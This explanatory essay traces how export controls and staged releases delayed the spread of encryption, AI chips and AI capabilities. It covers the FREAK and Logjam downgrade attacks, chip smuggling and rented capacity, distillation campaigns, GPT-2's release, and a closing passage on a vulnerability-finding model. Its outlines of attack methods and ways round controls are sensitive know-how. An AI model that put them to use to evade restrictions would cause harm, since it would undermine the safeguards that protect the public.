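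Delaying the spread of a technology used for attack gives people time to prepare defences, but encryption is itself a defence, so the export controls delayed the preparation. Only the intelligence agencies gained time to prepare, because they needed other ways to collect intelligence. They seem to have found some. *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (Adrian, Bhargavan et al., 2019) cites an American intelligence budget request for 2013 that gave priority to "groundbreaking cryptanalytic capabilities". It also argues that leaked documents are consistent with the NSA having broken a common kind of 1,024-bit key exchange. This doesn't show that the agencies needed the four years, since most of the evidence dates from more than a decade after the controls ended.

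### FREAK and Logjam

Netscape designed SSL, the system that protects connections to websites, while the controls were in force. A server had to handle both American browsers with strong encryption and exported ones with weak encryption, so each connection began with the browser and server agreeing on a type of encryption that both supported. After 2000 the weak export options had no purpose, but many server operators left them on.

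In 2015, researchers in France and Spain and at Microsoft found a flaw called FREAK. An attacker who could intercept a connection changed the browser's request for normal encryption into a request for export-grade RSA. If the server still supported this option, it replied with a 512-bit key. The browser should have rejected a key it had not requested, but a bug in OpenSSL and Apple's software made it accept the key. The attacker then factored the key and could read or alter the rest of the traffic.

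Factoring one key took about seven and a half hours and $104 of rented computing time. Many servers kept the same weak key until they restarted, so an attacker could use the result against many visitors. Green reports that 36.7 per cent of 14 million websites with trusted certificates still accepted export keys. These included the sites of the White House, the FBI's tip line and the NSA.

Logjam, which researchers disclosed later in 2015, was a similar attack on Diffie–Hellman key exchange, another public-key method. It exploited a flaw in the protocol itself, so even a browser without bugs was vulnerable. Many servers used the same 512-bit prime. After a week of computation on that prime, the researchers could break a connection in about a minute. Adrian and colleagues found that 8.4 per cent of the 539,000 secure sites among the million most popular were vulnerable.

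FREAK depended partly on a programming error and Logjam on a design mistake, but neither attack would have worked without a weak option to switch to. Servers had that option only because of a policy that had ended 15 years earlier. The government could repeal the policy, but it could not remove the effects from millions of computers that other people owned. The weak keys "were intended to be tractable only to NSA", as Adrian and colleagues put it, but after two decades of better algorithms and cheaper computing, almost anyone could break them.

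### Apple and message scanning

The current disputes are mostly about access to data at home. Apple's Advanced Data Protection keeps the keys to a customer's online storage on the customer's devices, so Apple cannot read the data even if a court orders it to. The British government gave Apple a technical capability notice, a secret order to maintain the ability to help investigators. In February 2025 Apple withdrew the feature from British users. Constantin (2026), in *Apple fights the UK's narrowed iCloud backdoor order*, reports that the government later limited its demand to UK users, and that Apple challenged this version too.

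On 19 November 2026 the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears national security cases, confirmed that the notice existed. The government had refused to confirm it for almost two years, according to Martin (2026) in *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *UK can’t keep its Apple encryption order secret, tribunal rules* that the judges said "anyone with even a passing interest" already knew. The judges have not yet considered whether the notice is lawful. A hearing is expected in the first half of 2027, according to *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026), which also reports that users outside Britain could still turn the feature on in late November.

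In May 2022 the European Commission proposed a law that would let authorities order messaging services to scan private messages for child sexual abuse material. The proposal covered encrypted services, which cannot read the messages they carry, so in practice a phone would have to check each message before encrypting it. Opponents argue that attackers or future governments could misuse a scanner on every phone. In November 2025 the EU's member governments dropped compulsory scanning from their negotiating position.

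Both governments' plans, like the 1990s controls, depend on controlling a few companies whose software most people use. They could therefore work against offenders who keep the default settings, and police do catch many criminals who take no precautions. But offenders who expect to be watched can install another program, as PGP's first users did, while everyone who keeps the default gets weaker protection.

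## AI chips: export controls since 2022

A trained AI model is a file, so anyone who has the file can copy it as easily as people copied PGP. But the chips used to train it are physical objects, and only a few companies can make the best ones. The United States has taken advantage of this since October 2022, using export controls on chips to restrict AI development in China.

In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) explain why chips are the easiest part of AI to control. Developers also need data and algorithms, but these are harder to contain because, unlike chips, they can be copied. A government can count chips and measure their speed, and it has a fair chance of noticing them because training a leading model takes thousands in one place. The H100, the Nvidia chip that most AI companies wanted in 2023, draws about 1.4 kilowatts,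 including its share of the power for the server and cooling. A cluster of 100,000 would draw about 140 megawatts, about as much as 115,000 American homes. Satellites can photograph the building and its power lines, though not the chips inside.

Unlike uranium, a chip keeps working for years after the sale. Sastry and colleagues accept that some dangerous specialised models need very little computing power, so controls on large clusters would miss them.

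### The supply chain

Making an advanced AI chip involves several steps that few companies can perform. The Californian company Nvidia designs most of the chips that train AI models but owns no factories. Design is the weakest chokepoint because Huawei and other Chinese companies now design capable chips. Their main difficulty is finding a plant that can make the chips in large numbers.

Chip plants print circuits on silicon with light, a process called lithography, and finer circuits need light of a shorter wavelength. Only the Dutch company ASML makes machines that use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. The Dutch government has kept EUV machines out of China since 2019, three years before the American rules. Chinese plants have older machines that use deep ultraviolet light. They can print finer circuits by exposing each layer several times, but the extra steps cause more defects.

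Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes Nvidia's chips and about 90% of the world's most advanced processors. Samsung and Intel also own EUV machines, but they have struggled to match TSMC's yield, the share of chips on each silicon wafer that work. Much of the difference comes from tacit knowledge that TSMC's engineers gained by running production lines for years.

A fast processor is of little use if it has to wait for data, so AI chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of memory chips stacked next to the processor. Nearly all HBM comes from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. Rhodium Group's early 2025 analysis *Silent Saboteurs* describes Huawei's Ascend AI chips as wholly dependent on Korean memory.

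Most of these steps take place outside the United States. The American government influences them by claiming authority over foreign goods made with American technology, which nearly every chip plant uses, and by pressing allies. That pressure has had limits. According to Rhodium Group, Japan and the Netherlands agreed to restrict spare parts and upgrades for machines already in Chinese plants, but not servicing. Parliament left a similar gap when it let mechanics emigrate but did not let machines be exported. The toolmakers argued that if their staff left, Chinese engineers trained on the equipment would soon replace them, and nobody outside China would know how the plants were progressing.

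### From October 2022 to the AI Diffusion Framework

On 7 October 2022 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began requiring licences for selling China advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them. It also stopped Americans from supporting China's advanced chip plants, so the American toolmakers Lam Research, KLA and Applied Materials had to withdraw their service engineers.

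The limit on chips was based on both how fast a chip calculates and how fast it exchanges data with other chips. Exchange speed matters because developers split the training of a large model across thousands of chips, which constantly share results. Nvidia responded with the H800, which calculated as fast as the H100 but had slower connections, and sold it legally in China for about a year. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s.

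In October 2023 BIS dropped the connection-speed test and relied mainly on "total processing performance" (TPP). This is the number of operations a chip performs per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800 (989 × 16). The new limit was 4,800, and Nvidia then designed the H20 to fall below it.

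| Nvidia chip | TPP, approximate | Memory speed, terabytes per second | Sales to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,800 | 3.35 | Restricted since October 2022 |
| H800 | 15,800 | 3.35 | Allowed until October 2023 |
| H20 | 2,400 | 4.0 | Allowed until April 2025, and again from July 2025 |
| H200 | 15,800 | 4.8 | Case-by-case licences since January 2026 |
| B200 | 36,000 | 8.0 | Too fast for the January 2026 policy |

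The H20 was poor for training but good for running finished models, because a chip running a model spends much of its time waiting for data from memory, and the H20's memory was faster than the H100's. On 2 December 2024, BIS restricted sales of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) itself to China. Rhodium Group notes that news of the plan had appeared six months earlier, giving Huawei ample time to stockpile.

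The AI Diffusion Framework of January 2025, issued a week before President Biden left office, extended the licensing system to the whole world. Eighteen close partners could buy chips freely, while China and other countries under American arms embargoes remained under an effective ban. Every other country faced a cap of 790 million TPP up to 2027, or about 50,000 H100s, though approved data-centre operators could exceed it. Large American cloud companies had to keep at least half their computing power in the United States. The framework also restricted exports of the parameters of the most advanced closed models.

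Companies were due to comply with the framework from 15 May 2025. That month, after protests from industry and allied governments, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce it. Rhodium Group had already criticised the framework for dividing the European Union's single market and for setting caps that might soon be out of date. The framework remained in the regulations, unenforced, for another 18 months.

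### H20 and H200 sales, and rented chips

President Trump's officials stopped H20 sales to China in April 2025 and allowed them again three months later, as Becher recounts in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. In January 2026 they went further and eased licensing for the H200, which is as fast as the H100 and has better memory. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review. A laboratory in the United States must test samples of each shipment, and the exporter must certify that the sale will not delay American customers' orders.

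Exports of a chip to China also cannot exceed half the number shipped to US customers. According to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*, three people with knowledge of the matter said that Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees BIS, pressed his staff to approve sales faster.

The January policy applied only to chips going to China. BIS still presumed that it would refuse a licence for chips going to a Chinese company's data centre in another country, such as Malaysia. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* dates the licence requirement for Chinese-owned companies outside China to November 2023. But a Chinese company barred from buying a leading Nvidia chip could still rent time on one in another country, according to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware*.

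A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts such rentals. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide, explains that exporters now need a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre providing more than 12 million TPP, or about 760 H200s, to Chinese-headquartered companies. DeepSeek's cluster of 2,048 H800s, at 32 million TPP, would have been nearly three times the limit. Linked data centres count together, so an operator cannot avoid the rule by splitting a cluster between two buildings.

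Exporters also need licences to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which American officials consider likely routes for diversion. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) lists two exemptions. American-headquartered companies can still receive chips in these countries, subject to monthly reports, and data centres can keep running recommendation systems for online shops and social media. The same rule finally removed most of the AI Diffusion Framework, including its controls on model parameters.

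Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the limit have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. BIS also says that some earlier rentals needed a licence, a position Morrison Foerster considers open to challenge. According to Garekar's *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* (2026), the rule could end South-east Asia's data-centre boom, and Singapore's government is studying its effects.

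### What officials wanted to achieve

American officials have given several reasons for the controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security described the 2023 rules as a response to China's "military-civil fusion", its policy of using civilian technology for military ends. In September 2022, shortly before the first rules, President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, had set the broader goal of keeping "as large of a lead as possible" in key technologies such as advanced chips.

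The Diffusion Framework also had a commercial purpose. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) called it essential that "the world's AI runs on American rails". When H20 sales resumed in July 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick argued that selling China weaker chips would get its developers "addicted" to American technology. The November 2026 rule is again meant to make it harder for Chinese companies to train advanced models, according to the text quoted in Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026).

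These aims conflict. Selling Chinese developers plenty of chips would encourage them to depend on Nvidia, but a government that wants the largest possible lead should sell them none. The military aim is the hardest to achieve with chip controls, because an army probably needs far fewer chips than a company that trains leading models and serves millions of users. Changing aims frequently also makes the controls less effective, because Chinese buyers can stockpile chips whenever sales are allowed.

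### How much computing power China has

The research group Epoch AI counted known AI supercomputers in March 2025 and found about 75 per cent of their computing power in the United States and 15 per cent in China. The count covered only a tenth to a fifth of the world's capacity, and Chinese companies have reason to hide what they own. Epoch AI also sorted machines by location, so a cluster in Malaysia rented to a Chinese company counted as Malaysian.

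China's own chip output was still small. In June 2025 Kessler told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 Ascend chips that year, while Nvidia was selling millions. But Huawei's main manufacturer, the Chinese company SMIC, was improving. Rhodium Group cites a Financial Times report that SMIC's yield on Ascend chips had risen from 20 to 40 per cent within a year, which would double the number of working chips from each wafer. Huawei also obtained parts made outside China. American officials told the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, that TSMC had made more than two million Ascend parts for intermediaries who passed them on to Huawei.

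Estimates of smuggling vary widely. The Center for a New American Security, another think tank, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a summary of data from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, estimates that restricted Nvidia chips using more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have reached China. At 1.4 to 2 kilowatts per chip, that would be roughly 750,000 to 1.1 million chips. The two estimates are not directly comparable, because the first covers a single year and the second appears to be a running total. Even if the true total is only half the second estimate, smuggling has brought in more chips than Huawei was expected to make in 2025.

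A large cluster may be visible, but its chips can pass through several companies and countries before anyone assembles it. Johnson reports that Megaspeed, a data-centre company under scrutiny by American policymakers, made deals for $12 billion of Nvidia chips, some of which may have gone to China. No equivalent of the IAEA visits data centres to count their chips. The Straits Times' *US to curb China’s access to AI chips* (2026) mentions reports that the Commerce Department ignored smuggling, and describes the November rule as partly an attempt to show that the department was now acting.

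It is too early to measure that rule's effect. AIAIAI.FYI reports that SemiAnalysis has tracked $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that customers delayed or cancelled after the rule. SemiAnalysis expects that Chinese companies may train their models at home and use data centres abroad mainly to run them.

### Distillation

Chip controls do not prevent distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The stronger model generates its answers on chips in an American data centre, and only the text has to reach China.

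A 2024 project at Shanghai Jiao Tong University illustrates the method. According to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation based on more than 300 Chinese documents, the researchers selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, a model that reasons through problems step by step. They translated the answers with a second OpenAI model, assembled 10,750 training examples in two languages, and used them to train Qwen2.5-72B, a model made by the Chinese company Alibaba. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the attraction was getting repeated use out of one expensive query.

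The technique is legal and common, and companies use it to make cheaper versions of their own models. The dispute is over using it on a competitor's model against the competitor's wishes. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict customers from using their models' outputs to build competing models, but these restrictions are hard to enforce because any customer who buys outputs can also save them.

In September 2026 three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of industrial-scale distillation. Their joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), alleges that the six companies extracted billions of tokens (words or pieces of words) in millions of requests since at least late 2024. The companies allegedly spread their requests over many providers and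 used resellers called "transfer stations" to get around American restrictions on access from China. The agencies believe that the Chinese government probably knew. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that American officials had warned in April that such copying could remove a model's safeguards.

Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique when American officials raised it at a meeting in Chengdu in July. An American official told Reuters that the Chinese officials were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but made no firm commitments. The Chinese embassy in Washington had denied earlier accusations, according to TechRadar's *Extraction and distillation*. American developers also build on Chinese models, though with permission. Hsiao (2026), in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each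 other's models*, reports that prominent American developers now base products on Chinese open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify.

Sources disagree about how much distillation has helped China to catch up. The American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Both sides have an interest in their answer, since distillation is a convenient explanation for American officials whose chip controls have let some chips through, and Chinese developers want credit for their own work.

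Distillation probably cannot have supplied most of V3's training text. DeepSeek trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens, and 10 billion tokens of American output would be less than 0.1 per cent of that. But a small amount of good material can matter a lot late in training, when developers teach a model to reason or write code. The Shanghai researchers used only 10,750 examples. A fair test would be to train the same model with and without the American answers, but only the companies have the data and computing power to do this at full scale.

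The two people's view seems closer to the evidence. DeepSeek published real efficiency improvements, and a developer that uses distillation still needs chips to train the new model and serve its users. Distillation also works best for catching up. The Shanghai researchers themselves warned that relying on it too heavily could leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs.

American companies can make distillation slower and more expensive by checking customers' identities and blocking suspicious accounts, but they are unlikely to stop it while they sell access to millions of people. In *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, Uren (2026) doubted that the American government's plan would worry Chinese companies much.

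### Self-sufficiency against a preserved lead

Critics argue that the controls gave China's chip industry the customers it needed. Before 2022, Chinese AI companies generally preferred Nvidia's chips and had little reason to help Huawei improve its own. Chinese regulators now encourage the switch to domestic chips, and they discouraged companies from buying Nvidia's H20 after American officials allowed its sale again in 2025. British machine makers and American software companies made much the same complaint about earlier export controls.

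China already wanted to be self-sufficient in chips before the controls. Its government had set up a national fund for the chip industry in 2014, eight years before the first rules, and would probably have kept spending without them. By early 2025, according to Rhodium Group, American policymakers assumed that the controls would speed up China's efforts and accepted this drawback. They hoped that Nvidia and its suppliers would improve fast enough to stay ahead of China, which is largely how Britain kept its lead in textiles.

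Export controls have so far worked better for chips than for AI models. SMIC ordered an extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine in 2018 and never received it. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a Chinese team including former ASML engineers had built a prototype that produced EUV light but had not yet made a working chip. The government aimed to produce working chips by 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 more realistic. If they are right, export controls on EUV machines will have delayed China's use of the technology by about a decade.

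The delay for models has been much shorter. DeepSeek released R1, its competitor to o1, only four months after OpenAI first showed o1 to the public. DeepSeek had bought H800s legally, and other Chinese companies have used smuggled or rented chips and distillation. The computing power needed for a given ability also keeps falling. Rhodium Group notes that DeepSeek named access to chips as a significant obstacle, so the controls probably slowed it down. But nobody knows whether R1 would otherwise have appeared weeks or many months earlier.

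The controls have therefore probably preserved an American lead in computing power while also giving China more reason to build a chip industry that would eventually make them useless. The United States has used some of the time gained to make its own supply safer. In 2022 Congress approved $39 billion in subsidies for chip factories, and TSMC has since begun making Nvidia chips in Arizona. Domestic production protects American companies if a war or blockade cuts off Taiwan, but it does not prepare anyone for the harmful uses of AI.

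## GPT-2: how a fixed AI capability becomes cheap

Chip controls can limit who trains the largest AI models, but training a model to any given level of ability takes less computing power every year. The language model GPT-2 is a well-documented example. OpenAI announced it on 14 February 2019 and withheld the full version for fear of misuse. By March 2026, a hobbyist could spend less than $50 to train a model that scored as well.

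### The staged release

GPT-2 learned to predict the next word from 8 million web pages. It could continue a few lines of text for a page or more, often coherently. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI feared that people would use it to write misleading news stories, impersonate others online, and automate spam, phishing and abusive posts. The full model had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. OpenAI released a version about 8 per cent of that size and withheld the full model, its training data and the training code.

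OpenAI didn't expect to keep the ability to itself. It acknowledged that some researchers could already reproduce and publish the model, and said it wanted to limit how many would do so at first and give people time to discuss the consequences. It released a model with 355 million parameters in May, one with 774 million in August, and the full one in November. OpenAI based the schedule partly on what others could do. In May, for example, it judged that many groups could already train a model similar to the one it was about to release.

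OpenAI's report on the process, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), describes the intervals as time to study risks and benefits before each larger release. Four outside research groups helped, and OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release* gives some of the results. People surveyed by Cornell University rated the full model's text 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, against 6.72 for the August version, and the small difference made OpenAI more willing to release the full model. The Middlebury Institute demonstrated, for four ideologies, that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to produce propaganda.

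The main defence OpenAI worked on was a program to detect machine-written text. The detector recognised about 95 per cent of the full model's output, but OpenAI had said in its *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* that a usable system probably needed at least 99.9 per cent. Suppose a social network carries a million posts, 10,000 of them machine-written, and the detector is wrong about 5 per cent of each kind. It catches 9,500 machine-written posts but flags 49,500 human ones, so about five out of six flags are false.

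The defence was therefore not ready when the delay ended. OpenAI released the model anyway, having seen no strong evidence of misuse, though it admitted it could not know of every threat. MIT Technology Review reported in August 2019 that OpenAI considered the staged release and the research partnerships worth repeating.

### Students with borrowed computers

By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and Nvidia had trained a model of the same kind with 8.3 billion parameters. Some of the replicators had few resources. Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Munich, described his work in *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* under the name ConnorJL. He had never used this type of model before. Google lent him the chips for free, and he spent about 200 hours and €600 to €800 of his own money. He planned to publish his model on 1 July unless someone gave him a convincing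 reason not to, but he didn't go ahead.

Two master's students at Brown University did publish theirs. *OpenGPT-2*, by Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, values the computing at about $50,000, which Google again provided. The students had no experience with language models and adapted the code of Grover, a similar model from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI. On most datasets their model predicted text about as well as GPT-2. It came out soon after OpenAI's August release, so the full capability was delayed by closer to six months than nine.

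Most of the others, including the Grover team and the software company Hugging Face, chose not to release their largest models. Similar restraint had been enough to pause some genetic engineering in 1974, but that pause only required people not to do certain experiments. With GPT-2, a single group that disagreed could end the delay for everyone by posting a file. The students argued that many others could do the same work, and that large models were the best available tool for detecting machine-written text.

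### Karpathy's reproductions

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, later tried to train a model as good as GPT-2 as cheaply as he could. In *Beating GPT-2 for <<$100*, he estimates that OpenAI's training run used 32 Google chips for 168 hours at $8 per chip-hour, or about $43,000. He compares models by their combined score on 22 tests.

| Date | Chips | Training time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
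| 2019 (OpenAI) | 32 TPU v3 | 168 hours | $43,000 |
| October 2025 | 8 H100 | about 12 hours | $290 |
| 29 January 2026 | 8 H100 | 3.04 hours | $73 |
| 4 March 2026 | 8 H100 | 2.02 hours | $48 |
| 14 March 2026 | 8 H100 | 1.65 hours | $40 |

The October figure follows from the rental price and running time in Willison (2025). The first March figure comes from the project's own page, *nanochat*, which adds that spare capacity sold at a discount could bring the cost down to about $15. RepoPilot, an automated summary of the project, lists the last record. (A much smaller version is cheaper still. In May 2024 Karpathy's software trained the smallest GPT-2 in 90 minutes, for about $20, on a server that Willison (2024) describes.)

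Willison (2026) quotes Karpathy's calculation that the cost fell 600-fold in seven years, or about 2.5-fold each year. Including the last record, the average is nearly 2.7-fold. The fall was far from steady, with a sevenfold drop in the five months to March 2026, when Karpathy and a few contributors were working on it. Switching to a training dataset from Nvidia cut the training time from 2.76 to 2.02 hours. The final improvement came from changes an AI agent made to the code, according to Apidog's *Train your own ChatGPT*.

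These are rental prices for one successful run and exclude failed experiments and salaries. The 22 tests also don't measure how convincing a model's fake news would be, so the cost of the ability OpenAI worried about may have fallen at a different rate. Standards have risen so much since 2019 that Karpathy describes using the finished model as "a bit like talking to a kindergartener".

### The access effect and the performance effect

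Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, distinguish two effects of falling costs. The access effect is that a given level of performance becomes cheaper, so more people can afford it. Training an image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021. The performance effect is that the same budget buys a better model.

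Both effects have the same two causes. Better hardware performs more operations per dollar, and better algorithms need fewer operations for the same result. These gains multiply, so if hardware improves by a factor of 1.3 a year and algorithms by a factor of 3, the combined annual factor g is 3.9.

Suppose a model costs C to train when it first appears. After t years the same performance costs C ÷ gᵗ. Someone with a budget of B can afford it once that figure has fallen to B, which happens after

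t = ln(C/B) ÷ ln(g) years.

If C is $100 million, B is $1 million and g is 4, the wait is 4.61 ÷ 1.39, or about 3.3 years. Someone with $10,000 has to wait another 3.3 years, because that is a hundredth of $1 million. After the first 3.3 years, a developer who still spends $100 million gets what would have cost $10 billion at the start.

The formula also shows why raising the price of computing does little to delay access to a fixed capability. If export controls force a buyer to pay smugglers twice the normal price, the extra delay is ln(2) ÷ ln(4) years, or six months. Even a tenfold price adds only 1.7 years.

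### How fast costs are falling

The hardware rate is better known, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites a figure of 1.3× a year. Estimates for algorithms vary much more. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares three between about 3× and 4× a year, including a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of 2× to 6×. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* considers 10× or more possible, and warns that changing some statistical assumptions could shift certain estimates by nearly a factor of ten. The highest figure, 60×, comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*.

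| Yearly gain from algorithms | g, with hardware at 1.3 | Years until a $100 million model costs $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.6 | 4.8 |
| 3 | 3.9 | 3.4 |
| 6 | 7.8 | 2.2 |
| 10 | 13 | 1.8 |
| 60 | 78 | 1.1 |

MIRI identified the models that reached each score on a set of benchmarks with the least training, and measured how quickly that minimum fell. It averaged the results using weights chosen by judgement. One commenter on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress* called a rate of 60 an overestimate, but also thought 3 was too low because the lower estimates leave out distillation and the further training that developers give a model after its first, general stage. Anyone trying to catch up can use both methods, so the low estimates probably understate how quickly a dangerous ability spreads. A rate between 3 and 10 seems most plausible, which gives a controller about 2 to 3.5 years in this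 example.

However, g may not be the same for everyone. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the progress between 2017 and 2023 to a new model design and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data, both of which help large training runs much more than small ones. Progress at small budgets was much slower. Karpathy's results fit this pattern. If hardware accounts for a factor of 1.3 in his 2.5, everything else improved by a factor of only 1.9 a year. An individual may therefore have to wait longer for a given ability than the formula predicts.

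The performance effect is just as hard to measure. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compared models with similar training budgets and found gains of 0.1 to 1.6 points a year on its capability scale, with a median of 0.4.

### Frontier targets and fixed-capability targets

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, thinks debates about controlling AI often confuse two aims. One is to control a frontier target, meaning whatever systems are the most advanced at the time. The other is to control a fixed-capability target, meaning one set level of ability, such as being able to help a novice attack a power grid, no matter who has it or how cheap it becomes. She argues in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that controls on computing can work for frontier targets but will fail for fixed-capability ones.

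For example, the November 2026 limit on renting chips to Chinese companies is about 760 H200s. If algorithms improve threefold a year, that many chips will be able to do in two years what takes about 6,800 today. This matters little if the aim is to keep Chinese companies from training the best models of 2028, which will probably need far larger clusters. But to keep one particular ability equally far out of reach, the government would have to cut the limit to a ninth over those two years.

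*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives the example of a model that needed 10,000 H100s in 2022 and about 1,000 two years later. At the same rate, it would need about 14 after six years and one after eight and a half. *The Closing Window* (2026) concludes that control through computing power would probably become infeasible if a single consumer graphics card could train a catastrophically dangerous model.

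Toner compares this with an imaginary world in which a bomb needs less and less uranium. Inspectors would begin with enrichment plants and end up investigating anyone with enough land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. A real bomb still takes kilograms of material, but a government that kept trying to contain a fixed AI capability would have to watch a growing number of people, with less and less success.

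She was responding to Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who proposed to keep dangerous AI from terrorists by tracking chips, securing model parameters and building in safeguards. Toner objects to treating these measures as a permanent barrier, not to the measures themselves. She supports limited efforts to delay the spread of an ability so that defenders have more time to adapt. She adds that many people who argue for nonproliferation say, when pressed, that they want only a delay of a year or two, which is close to her own position.

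At first the two targets are the same, because a new general ability usually appears in a frontier model, and whoever controls the frontier controls the ability too. As the cost falls, controlling the frontier no longer controls the ability, and a policy that worked in the first year can look successful for some time after it has stopped protecting anyone. Some abilities may never require a frontier model. Pilz and colleagues note that training AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about a thousandth of the computation used to train GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI developed around the same time.

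### Smaller models, added tools and scattered chips

*Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (Kembery, 2024) describes several ways to get a capability, other than training a model from scratch, that could escape controls on large clusters. Microsoft trained its small Phi models on textbook-style material, some of it written by GPT-3.5, and they matched models with about twice as many parameters. Developers can also shrink a finished model by storing its parameters less precisely or removing some of them.

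Users can also add abilities to a model they already have by giving it tools, having it work through a problem in steps, or training it a little further on a particular subject. Kembery cites an estimate by Davidson and colleagues that such changes can improve a model as much as 5 to 20 times more training computation would, for less than 1 per cent of the training cost. With g at 4, that saves about one to two years of waiting. A model that was harmless when released may therefore become harmful later.

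Decentralised training spreads the work over many sites, so that no single building attracts attention. Kembery describes research at Google DeepMind that combined components of 150 million parameters each to match a model with 1.3 billion parameters, in 45 per cent less training time. In mid-2024 decentralised training was still a minor threat, because Akash, a marketplace for spare computing, offered only 85 A100 chips, while a mid-sized AI company might own 5,400. But the access effect also reduces the number of chips that a scattered network needs.

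### What keeps the leaders ahead

Leading developers benefit from the same improvements as everyone else, and they also spend more each year. The computing power used to train the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. If algorithms also improve threefold a year, the leaders' effective computing power grows by a factor of 15. For a follower with a constant budget, it grows by a factor of only 3.9. On these figures, the gap widens almost fourfold every year, even as older capabilities become cheaper.

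That lead can protect other people if developers use the better model for defence. A leading developer's model might find the flaws in a program before someone can exploit them with a weaker model. Pilz and colleagues doubt that this works in biology, where even a very capable model might not find a cure for a toxin that someone designed with a weaker one. The lead also loses value as performance on a task nears its ceiling. Computers have read handwritten digits with more than 99 per cent accuracy since the early 2000s, so a bigger model can hardly improve on that.

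Running a model costs money too. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, needs 13 H100s just to hold it in memory. At the $3 an hour per chip that Karpathy assumes, they cost about $40 an hour, which many criminals could afford. A thousand copies running around the clock would cost about $28 million a month, so cost hinders large operations more than a single attack. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of reaching a given benchmark score with a leading model has dropped by a factor of 5 to 10 a year.

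Secret know-how may hold followers back more. GPT-2 was unusually easy to copy because it was mainly a larger version of a model OpenAI had already described. Leahy still had to guess some training settings, and the Brown students tried several times to get details from OpenAI's researchers without success. Four years later, OpenAI published almost nothing about how it built GPT-4. Pilz and colleagues think that improvements now spread mostly when employees change jobs, as they did when mechanics left Lancashire.

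The formula assumes that followers learn of every improvement at once. If algorithms improve threefold a year and hardware improves by a factor of 1.3, followers who can buy the same hardware as everyone else but learn of better algorithms a year late need about ten months longer to reach a given ability. This extra delay lasts only while the methods stay secret, so it can end much sooner if a developer publishes them or an employee takes them to a competitor.

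## Claude Mythos: what a restricted release bought in 2026

A company that is first to build a dangerous AI model can keep it on its own servers and decide who may use it. OpenAI did this for nine months with GPT-2, when the danger was mostly hypothetical. Anthropic did the same in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, which had already found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software. This time defenders could use the delay to repair specific flaws, and Anthropic published figures on their progress.

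The model was dangerous because it could find vulnerabilities, flaws that let an outsider misuse a program, and write exploits, the code that takes advantage of those flaws. Attackers need both skills, but so do defenders, who have to find a flaw before they can fix it and often write an exploit to confirm that it is real.

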